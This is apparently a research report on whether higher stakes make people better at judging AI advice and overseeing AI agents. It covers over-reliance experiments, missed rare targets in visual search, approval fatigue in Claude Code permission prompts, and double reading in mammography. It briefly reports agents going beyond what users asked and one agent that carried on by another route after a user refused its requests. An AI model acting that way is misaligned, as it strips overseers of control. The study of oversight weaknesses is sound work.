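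Green and Daniels note that professional golfers concentrate harder on putts that save them from losing a stroke than on equally difficult putts that would gain them one, although every stroke counts the same in the final score. Andersen and colleagues report that this costs even the best players more than $1.2 million a year in winnings. The golfers treat a loss as more serious than an equal gain, so they respond to a difference in stakes that exists only in their minds.

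Game shows offer ordinary people enormous sums for simple choices. In *Deal or No Deal*, a contestant picks a sealed briefcase that holds an unknown prize. She then opens other briefcases, ruling out the prizes inside them, while a "banker" repeatedly offers to buy hers. In "Deal or No Deal?" (2008), Post, van den Assem and colleagues analyzed 151 contestants from the Netherlands, Germany and the United States. The top prize in the Dutch version was €5 million.

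Contestants took more risks after bad luck or very good luck than when the game had gone roughly as expected. One Dutch contestant had two briefcases left, worth €10 and €10,000. The banker offered him €6,000, more than the average of the two, but he refused and went home with €10. Nobody can prove he was wrong to gamble, but under the standard theory of choice, his decision should have depended only on what he could still win, not on his earlier bad luck.

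The television episodes alone don't show how choices change with the size of the stakes, but the researchers also ran the game in a classroom, first with much smaller prizes and then with prizes ten times larger than those. Earlier luck influenced the students in the same way as the television contestants. The comparison is rough, but the larger prizes made little difference to the students' choices. If the same is true of people who oversee AI, a reviewer who has spent all morning on failed repairs may be too willing to approve a risky one in the afternoon, even when the company's database depends on it.

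## Experiments on people using AI advice when more is at stake

Umpires and investors decide without a machine suggesting the answer, but the reviewer of the AI coding agent's changes might have a second AI system to assist her by labeling each change safe or dangerous. Her error rate would then depend partly on whether she can tell its good advice from its bad advice.

### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

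Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice. Experimenters need questions with known answers to measure either one. Each participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. Participants over-rely if they drop a right answer to match wrong advice, and under-rely if they keep a wrong answer despite right advice.

Experimenters need to count both how often people follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, because people can reduce one error by making more of the other. Suppose the assistant contradicts the reviewer's first judgment on 100 changes, and is right about 60 of them and wrong about 40. She accepts its advice 80 percent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Then the company starts to hold her responsible for lost data. The table shows two ways she might respond.

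| Reviewer's behavior | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| She trusts the assistant less | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| She gets better at spotting wrong advice | 20 | 12 | 32 |

Over-reliance falls by the same amount whether a person gets better at spotting wrong advice or merely trusts the assistant less, but in the second case she makes more errors than before. The two responses look the same in an experiment where the advice is always wrong.

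In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to measure both errors. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and 702 young members of the public in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. People could change their answers after hearing from an AI system or a human analyst. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

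Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure is probably too high. The cadets' figure comes from 516 rounds, roughly the number of easy rounds in which they received any AI advice. It therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

### Why higher stakes might reduce over-reliance

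People may accept an AI system's answer just to save themselves work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put this into a formula. A person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem herself will accept when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is what the effort of solving costs her, γ is her reward for a right answer and β is her penalty for a wrong one.

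Suppose checking a change takes effort that a reviewer values at $5, and being right instead of wrong is worth $50 to her. She will accept the assistant's answer even if it is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than her own. If being right is worth $5,000 to her, she will tolerate a gap of only 0.1 points, so higher stakes almost eliminate this kind of over-reliance.

But the formula assumes she knows how accurate the assistant is. If she wrongly believes it is more accurate than she is, she will accept its answers no matter how high the stakes are.

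### Wrong advice about films

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested how people respond to AI advice that they don't know is wrong. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six hard questions about details in films, such as the color of a turtle in a cartoon. Some participants could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong. Stronger models often got most of them right, so the experiments don't measure how often AI misleads people in ordinary use.

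Everyone could answer "I don't know". In the first experiment, which had 314 participants and no payment for accuracy, people without AI did so on 36 percent of questions and people with access to it on 6 percent. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people and AI answers recorded in advance. The gap grew, to 44 percent without AI and 3 percent with access to it.

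The other three experiments added stakes. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by saying "I don't know". In the first, the payment rule was explained once and people rated their confidence in each answer. The next repeated the rule with every question and dropped the confidence ratings. The last also displayed the AI's advice automatically, so nobody could avoid it.

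In the table, the first figure in each cell is for people with no money at stake and the second is for people who could gain or lose money. Wrong answers are calculated by subtracting the other two columns from the total.

| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule explained once (812 people) | None | 17% → 21% | 28% → 33% | 55% → 46% |
| Rule explained once | On request | 1% → 2% | 10% → 17% | 89% → 81% |
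| Rule repeated (843 people) | None | 32% → 41% | 28% → 27% | 40% → 32% |
| Rule repeated | On request | 2% → 8% | 11% → 16% | 88% → 76% |
| Advice automatic (853 people) | None | 35% → 39% | 27% → 27% | 38% → 34% |
| Advice automatic | Always shown | 1% → 7% | 7% → 14% | 92% → 79% |

In all three experiments, people with AI advice answered better when money was at stake. But they still gave far more wrong answers than people who had neither advice nor money at stake. They also said "I don't know" on at most 8 percent of questions, compared with 17 to 41 percent for people without AI.

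Under the payment rule, the average person who saw automatic advice would have lost about 39 cents over the six questions, compared with about 4 cents for the average person without advice. A loss of 39 cents is roughly as much as the basic fee for taking part, which was 30 pence.

The confidence ratings suggest why people with AI advice kept answering. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 76 when nothing was at stake and 74 when money was. Without AI, the averages were 30 and 38. The payment rule gave people a reason to admit ignorance only if they were less than 50 percent sure, and most people with AI advice thought they knew the answer.

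People consulted the AI less when money was at stake. On average, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the experiment that explained the rule once, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the one that repeated it. But this can't fully explain their better answers, because right answers also doubled when the advice appeared automatically. Some people must have read the advice and overruled it. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants looked the answers up elsewhere. If many had, money should also have helped the people without AI, and in the last two experiments it didn't.

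This still doesn't show that people got better at recognizing wrong advice. Under the study's scoring rules, only about two of the 18 recorded suggestions contained an acceptable answer, so someone who copied every suggestion would have got roughly 11 percent right. Anyone who knew a little about films could beat that by ignoring the AI on questions chosen at random.

### Paying people to think for themselves

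The experiment that Holstein and colleagues ran is more informative here, because it included good advice as well as bad. They gave 180 people five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was, and chose either to accept the answer or to solve the problem themselves. There were 60 people in each of three payment schemes:

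- In the standard scheme, a right answer earned 6 pence however the person reached it.
- In the static scheme, a right answer earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if the person had chosen to solve the problem.
- In the dynamic scheme, a right answer also earned 3 pence, and solving the problem earned another 6 pence, but only on photographs where the AI's confidence was low.

Participants could earn at most £1.80 in every scheme, so the experiment changed which behavior the money rewarded but kept the total at stake the same.

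| Measure | Standard | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer accepted, where people usually do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| AI's answer accepted, where the AI usually does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Right answers, where people usually do better | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Right answers, where the AI usually does better | 81% | 84% | 87% |
| Right answers overall | 64% | 63% | 65% |

On photographs where people usually do better than the AI, the two bonuses reduced over-reliance by 7 and 9 percentage points. But they reduced acceptance of the AI's advice much more, by 44 and 21 points, on photographs where the AI usually does better. Even the dynamic bonus, which rewarded independence only when the AI was unsure, made people less willing to accept good advice.

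Oddly, accuracy on those photographs went up. One reason is that many people chose to solve the problem and then submitted the AI's answer anyway. This happened 45 percent of the time in the static scheme, 32 percent in the dynamic scheme and 17 percent in the standard scheme. Some had no doubt looked at the photograph and agreed with the AI. But participants also said they chose to solve problems when they already agreed with the AI, to collect the bonus. The fall in acceptance therefore overstates how much more people thought for themselves.

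Holstein and colleagues report that the dynamic bonus significantly improved accuracy, but this is doubtful. Even the 7-point gain on photographs where people do better is only a quarter of a standard deviation, too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 60 people in each group. The bonus also made the work more tiring, and people finished about 24 photographs instead of 25.

A company that pays its reviewer extra for each change she checks by hand could have the same problem. She can click the button that says she checked the change herself, then copy the assistant's verdict.

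### Small payments

Bonuses like 10 cents and 6 pence are normal in this research. *Incentive-Tuning* reviewed 97 studies of people making decisions with AI and found that 52 mentioned a bonus. It quotes examples such as 5 cents for each correctly labeled review, up to $1 for accurate forecasts, and $5 for getting more than 65 percent of answers right. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amount.

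Some researchers said the bonus was there to simulate real stakes, but a dollar or two is very little compared with the consequences of a medical or legal decision. Only 12 of the 97 studies discussed how pay might have affected their results. A few varied the pay on purpose, and *Incentive-Tuning* describes two of these. Rewards affected over-reliance in one, but in the other the amount at stake made no difference to how much people trusted a model, at least within the small range tested. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing them doesn't reveal much about the effect of money.

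### Imagined deaths

Other researchers ask people to imagine that lives are at risk. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people play drone operators. They saw eight pictures in quick succession, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians, and then had to remember which symbol had appeared on one of them. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

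To make the simulation feel serious, the researchers first showed people pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, according to UC Merced's *Study*, a news story from Holbrook's university. They also urged everyone to treat the simulation as real.

People deferred to the robot even though it had told them that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with the 135 people in the first experiment, they changed their answers 58 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent. When it disagreed with the 423 people in the second, they changed their answers 67 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65 to 41 percent.

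These figures measure how much people over-relied on the AI, but not whether the imagined deaths made them more or less careful, because Holbrook and colleagues had no comparison group doing the same task with trivial consequences. The task was also hard, and people were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, so they had little reason to stick to them.

The story does seem to have affected which mistake people preferred to risk. They were less likely to change their answer when they had first said the target was civilian than when they had first said it was an enemy.

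In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested 62 US military cadets who had worked with a robot or human adviser for three months. The cadets had to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 30 of them changed their answer, and the robot was about as persuasive as the human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of the 30 changed their answer again. This shows that people may not hold firmly to a judgment just because it concerns life and death, but it isn't evidence of over-reliance, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer.

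Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross compared different levels of imagined harm in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). Their two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of an AI system that recommends military targets, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that people were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the AI than when it came from human intelligence officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it closed when people got more detailed information.

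Holbrook's participants trusted a robot too much, while these soldiers distrusted an AI system most when the consequences were worst. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone who has forgotten a symbol has little to go on except the robot, whereas a soldier considering a strike can refuse without producing a better answer. But willingness to approve a strike doesn't measure accuracy, because the soldiers' caution would have been a mistake wherever the AI was right and the strike was justified.

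Experiments with imagined stakes can show how a description of harm changes people's choices if a comparison group reads about a smaller harm. They can't show how people behave when a real death or an official inquiry may follow. Participants are safe whatever they choose, and knowing that researchers are watching could make them more careful than they would be late in an ordinary shift.

### Better detection or less trust

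So far, higher stakes seem mainly to make people consult and trust AI advice less. Holbrook's participants could tell wrong advice from right to some extent, since they deferred to the AI more often when their first answer had been wrong, but none of these experiments clearly shows that higher stakes improve this ability. To test whether they do, researchers would need to mix right and wrong advice and vary only the stakes.

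Trusting her assistant less can still help the reviewer, depending on how good the assistant is. Suppose she has only two possible answers and can't tell good advice from bad. Trusting the assistant less then reduces her errors only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases where they disagree. A good assistant would usually be right in those cases, so overruling it more often would increase her errors.

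But some of her errors do more harm than others. If high stakes make her doubt the label "safe", she will reject some harmless changes but may catch a command that deletes the database. If she also doubts the label "dangerous", she may approve that command after the assistant has correctly warned her about it. Holbrook's participants were more reluctant to give up the answer that spared lives, which suggests that people who can picture the harm may be more likely to doubt advice that would cause it than advice that would prevent it.

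## Watching for rare failures and approving AI actions

In most of the experiments so far, people knew what was at stake before they decided. Enke and colleagues announced the bonus before they asked the question, and an umpire knows the score before the pitch. The reviewer of the AI coding agent's changes often has to work out the stakes herself, and high stakes can't make her more careful until she notices them. Dangerous commands are scattered among hundreds of harmless ones, and many aren't labeled with what they could destroy.

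Suppose she recognizes 60 percent of dangerous commands as possibly dangerous, and checks those so carefully that she wrongly approves only 2 percent of them. The other 40 percent look routine to her, and she approves half of those. Her error rate on dangerous commands is

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 50% = 21.2%

If she never made a mistake on the commands she recognized as dangerous, her error rate would still be 20 percent, because she would still make mistakes on the dangerous ones she took for routine. If she recognized 80 percent of dangerous commands instead of 60, her error rate would fall to 11.6 percent.

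### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists study this problem by asking people to search images for something that seldom appears. The best-known experiment is by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005). People in it missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this higher miss rate for rare targets the low-prevalence effect.

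*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People were about as good at telling targets from everything else whether targets were common or rare, but when targets were rare, they wanted more evidence before reporting one. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts in how much evidence people wanted, so the published results may exaggerate the effect.

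Wanting more evidence makes sense for an umpire, whose two kinds of mistake are about equally bad, but not for the reviewer. If one change in 1,000 would destroy a database worth $1 million, approving a change without checking it costs $1,000 on average. If needlessly rejecting a harmless change costs $100, she should reject anything she can't check. Dangerous changes would have to be ten times rarer, about one in 10,000, before approving unchecked changes cost no more than rejecting them.

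Trained professionals also miss rare targets. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 scans in a separate session, where half the scans showed cancer. They had missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic but only 12 percent in the later session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

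This result bears directly on Thaler's question because the stakes seemed higher in the clinic, where the radiologists had every reason to think that missing a cancer would harm a patient. Yet they missed far fewer cancers in the later session, when they were only taking part in a study. Concern for patients may have made them more careful in the clinic, but not enough to make up for how rarely cancers appeared there.

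*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that airport screeners show the effect too. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95 percent for baggage screeners, but that figure alone doesn't show how much the rarity of targets raises the miss rate.

Some of the best data on very rare targets come from the smartphone game *Airport Scanner*, in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in luggage. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They may have found the rarest items hard to recognize because they had hardly ever seen them, but a reviewer of AI actions has the same problem.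 Even if she sees a dangerous action once a month, she may see a particular kind, such as a command that quietly turns off the backups, only once in her career.

### Payment, feedback and rest

Incentives help somewhat. Kunar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when they were rewarded for correct answers and penalized for misses. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards were unequal than when every target carried the same reward. But when rarity and reward had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

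Kunar and colleagues also tested whether people search better when they think the task matters. They asked 40 people without medical training to look for cancers in breast scans, 4 percent of which contained a cancer. Half read a neutral description of screening. The other half read a more emotional description of the harm from wrong diagnoses and how careful searching might help to save lives. The second group missed fewer cancers, with no clear increase in false alarms, and spent longer on scans without cancer.

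This experiment is encouraging because it changed how important the task seemed without changing anyone's pay. But each group had only 20 people, and participants' ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue did not clearly improve. They seem mostly to have become more willing to report a cancer. In another of the experiments, signing a pledge to do their best helped people find a letter T among Ls, but it made no difference for people searching breast scans.

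Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets in studies where they learned after every image whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that a harmless image was harmless. The reviewer gets similar feedback each time she approves a change and nothing breaks.

Kunar and colleagues tried false feedback instead. They told some people that they were missing about 40 percent of cancers while most people missed 20 percent. These people then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. When the researchers gave false feedback about both kinds of mistake, false alarms rose and misses didn't fall.

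*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including forcing people to answer more slowly. People found more rare targets with only one of them, which inserted short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback. That remedy also led to more false alarms.

A company could plant fake dangerous commands among a reviewer's real work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that spreading test images with known targets through a task reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the test images showed the same target that people later had to find. So the reviewer might become good at catching only the dangers that her employer thought to plant.

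*Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes a more promising approach. The researchers asked people to pick the item in each image that looked most like a target, instead of asking whether a target was present. This greatly reduced the effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. A company could try this by asking the reviewer to mark the riskiest line of every change before approving it.

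The evidence on rest is weaker. In the experiment on the importance of screening, both groups could take a break after every 100 scans, so the results don't show whether breaks help. Umpires seem to recover their attention in the two minutes between half-innings. But if the reviewer approves too readily because she has learned to expect harmless changes, she will probably still expect them after a rest.

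### Ten harmful actions among 10,000

Suppose an AI agent proposes 10,000 actions and ten of them are harmful. The table shows how many of the ten would get past a reviewer who missed them at the rates measured in these studies. The last column assumes that misses are independent.

| Miss rate taken from | Share missed | Harmful actions approved, on average | Chance of approving at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
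| Wolfe's experiment, targets in 50% of images | 7% | 0.7 | 52% |
| Wolfe's experiment, targets in 1% of images | 30% | 3 | 97% |
| *Airport Scanner*, items seen less than 0.15% of the time | 73% | 7.3 | Almost 100% |

The third row may be the most relevant, because ten in 10,000 is 0.1 percent. We would learn almost nothing from her overall accuracy, since she could approve all 10,000 actions unread and still be right 99.9 percent of the time.

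Reading commands differs from searching images, so these are rough estimates. But the same bias appears in work that AI developers depend on. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labeling images missed more targets when targets were rarer. Combining several people's labels usually reduced mistakes, but the effect of rarity remained. In one version, where 10 percent of the images were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining their labels did not lower the miss rate. Their errors were partly systematic, because rarity had made all of them more likely to miss targets.

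The UK AISI lists this as an unsolved problem for people who audit AI systems, because they may have to watch for rare failures in a stream of nearly faultless work.

### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has long asked users for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent.

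These figures don't prove that users approve without reading. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the rest are fine, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them, and so will a careless one who rejects one in 1,000 at random. To tell the two apart, someone has to plant dangerous requests and count how many each reviewer catches.

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Only 13.6 percent rejected the command. At that rate, about 8.6 of the ten harmful actions in the example would get through.

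Testers rejected the dangerous command about 17 percent of the time when they saw it early in a session, but only 5 percent of the time after they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic calls this kind of drop approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Ordinary users reject 3 percent of requests, so by then testers were doing little better than someone who rejects requests at random at that rate. Testers may have been tired, or 50 harmless requests in a row may have taught them to expect another. The drop could also arise because testers who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 requests.

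The experiment has other weaknesses. The testers had no files of their own to lose and might have been more careful with a real project. Anthropic also ran the study to support its decision to replace most permission requests with an automated check. That check blocked 89 percent of the same commands and let 116 through, and the testers caught only six of those. Having a person like these testers also review every request would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

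Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An earlier version of the automated check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

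Neither article shows whether users check irreversible actions more carefully, because neither gives separate approval rates for actions that users can and can't undo. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, so they aren't approving everything out of habit. But someone may reject a plan because she would prefer a different design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether users would notice a dangerous command.

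Anthropic still recommends human review of Claude's actions when those actions make high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on. This may be good advice, because an engineer who has set aside an hour to review a change she knows is dangerous is better placed to catch a problem than a tester clicking through routine requests. But the experiment didn't test that kind of review, so its error rate is unknown.

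### Requests that hide the stakes

Many users no longer see approval requests. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, nearly half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had created rules that let it run almost any command without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request didn't tell users enough to make an informed decision. Some reports fall into both groups.

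An approval request may show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks like a routine installation step, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in setup.py. The user would have to open that file to learn whether it deletes anything, and she has no reason to do so when the request looks routine.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation when an action would be hard to undo. It also describes a user who refused several requests from an agent, which then carried on by another route. In that situation, the reviewer has to recognize the danger every time. If she has a 70 percent chance of catching each attempt and the agent tries three routes to the same harmful result, she has only a 34 percent chance of stopping all three.

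Warnings don't guarantee closer reading, though. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared when a chatbot's answer seemed risky. People said they checked consequential or doubtful claims more often, and they rated 80 percent of the warnings about relying on health or legal advice as helpful. But they usually continued without responding to the warnings, and the researchers found no significant overall increase in direct scrutiny. People may have checked only the answers that mattered, which would be a good result, or they may have remembered being more careful than they were.

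### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, and override or stop it. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products, according to the leasing industry federation Leaseurope. Article 14 sets no maximum error rate for overseers and doesn't require anyone to test them with planted failures.

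U.S. military policy has a similar gap. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, governs weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The weapon must perform reliably under realistic conditions, but the directive gives no figure for how often the person must be right. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, who worries that a hasty revision could weaken human judgment. A Senate defense bill would write the requirement for human judgment into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would involve.

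## More time, second opinions and procedures for grave decisions

Most of the evidence so far concerns one person deciding alone, but organizations seldom make their gravest decisions that way. Before a risky operation, a hospital may take extra time, call in a specialist, ask a second doctor to read the scan and have the whole team go through a checklist. An organization could therefore become much more reliable as the stakes rise even if none of its members do. This is the best reply to the flat results from Nairobi, and it is partly right, but most of these measures reduce errors by less than people expect.

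### Having to explain the decision

The measure that takes the fewest resources is accountability, which here means that people expect to explain their decisions to someone else. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Philip Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps when people expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know what that audience thinks, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

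In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested these conditions by asking 325 people for their views on four political issues, such as the death penalty. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to defend their views in a recorded conversation with a stranger. People who knew the stranger's politics shifted their opinions toward the stranger's. People who didn't know the stranger's politics thought about the issues in a more complex and self-critical way, unless they had already committed to a position. Those who had committed mostly looked for reasons they were right. Because the issues had no agreed answers, the experiment measured how people thought, not whether they were correct.

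Expecting to explain a judgment can help professionals too. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* describes an experiment in which 85 judges and other legal professionals read 18 pieces of evidence, without taking notes, about whether the head of a bankrupt organization had mismanaged it. Those who expected to explain their judgment face to face to colleagues and professors remembered more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes about it. In two earlier versions, one with 86 students and one with 77 professional regulators, participants were told only in the instructions that someone would assess their judgments. This had no effect, and some participants had missed it. Training seemed to matter more in those versions, since almost half of the regulators made no mistakes about the evidence, compared with 8 percent of the students.

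*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments and reports that accountability has many desirable effects on how people decide and behave. But most such experiments use students in laboratories, and the effects are smaller among professionals. In *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasize the information that would please the people they answered to over the most accurate information.

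Tetlock and Mellers explain in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* why accountability can't remove every error. For example, intelligence analysts judging which countries are developing nuclear weapons will get some cases wrong however much pressure they are under, because some countries with weapons programs look just like some without them. Fear of blame for missing a program may only lead analysts to raise more false alarms.

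If the person reviewing the AI coding agent's changes answers to a manager who wants the software out by Friday, she will probably find reasons to approve them. Her employer would do better to tell her in advance that she will have to explain some of her decisions to a respected engineer whose views she doesn't know.

### The arithmetic of a second opinion

A second opinion seems safer than accountability because it doesn't depend on anyone trying harder. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 10 percent of dangerous commands, and a command runs only if both approve it. If their mistakes are unrelated, 1 percent of dangerous commands (10 percent of 10 percent) will get past both.

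However, two reviewers tend to miss the same commands, because some are hard for everyone and because colleagues often share the same training and false beliefs. If each misses a share m, and their misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m)

An r of 0 means their misses are unrelated, and an r of 1 means they miss exactly the same commands. The table shows what happens when m is 10 percent.

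| Correlation (r) | Dangerous commands both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The correlation would be 0.5 if, for example, the reviewers automatically reached the same verdict on half of the commands and judged the other half independently. In that case a third reviewer would barely help. All three would miss the same 5.05 percent of dangerous commands, and adding more reviewers could not bring that figure below 5 percent.

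### Two readers for each mammogram

Breast screening shows how strongly trained readers' mistakes are correlated. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. Two radiologists read each examination without knowing the other's opinion, and the clinic called the woman back if either saw something suspicious. The first readers found 616 cancers and the second readers found another 82. Doctors diagnosed 162 more in the roughly two years before the next screening.

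The first readers therefore missed 28 percent of these 860 cancers, and both readers missed 19 percent. If the two readers were equally good, r was about 0.5. If their mistakes had also been unrelated, both would have missed about 70 of the cancers instead of 162. Some of the 162 probably weren't visible at the screening, which makes the readers' mistakes look more closely related than they were, but a second reader still couldn't have caught those cancers.

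The second readers also caused 530 more false alarms, between six and seven for each extra cancer they found. These extra cancers were less aggressive on average, so finding one may have prevented less harm than finding a typical cancer. The second reading was cheap, though, because radiologists' time made up less than a tenth of the €66 cost of each screening.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) studied 401,682 women in England whose mammograms two people had read independently. The first readers did not flag 3,343 of the 6,856 women who turned out to have cancer, and the second readers flagged only 418 of those 3,343. This gives an r of about 0.8. But the 6,856 cases include 2,504 cancers that doctors found only at the next scheduled screening, and many of these may not have been visible on the earlier mammogram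 or may not have existed yet. If neither reader flagged any of them, leaving them out would lower r to about 0.5, close to the Dutch figure.

English clinics also used arbitration to settle disagreements between readers. One or both readers flagged at least 392 women who had cancer but were not diagnosed at that screening, either because arbitration overruled the reader or because further tests found nothing. So an organization can ask for a second opinion, receive a correct warning and still reach the wrong conclusion.

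The value of a second opinion also depends on who gives it. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* studied eight Dutch radiologists and found that double reading raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9 to 68.6 percent. Second readers caught 37 cancers that the first readers had missed. The two radiologists who specialized in breast imaging caught 25 of them.

Computers can replace some of this second reading. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* describes a 2008 study in which one reader using an older kind of computer aid found 7.02 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.06 for two readers. The single reader called back slightly more women.

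*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of a much larger trial with modern AI, in which 105,934 Swedish women were randomly assigned to standard double reading or to screening with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest.

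HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports that 1.55 women per 1,000 received a cancer diagnosis between screenings after AI-supported screening, compared with 1.76 after standard screening. That difference, about 82 women versus 93, could easily be due to chance, but the trial established that AI support was no worse. Earlier results showed that AI-supported screening detected 29 percent more cancers without more false alarms and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

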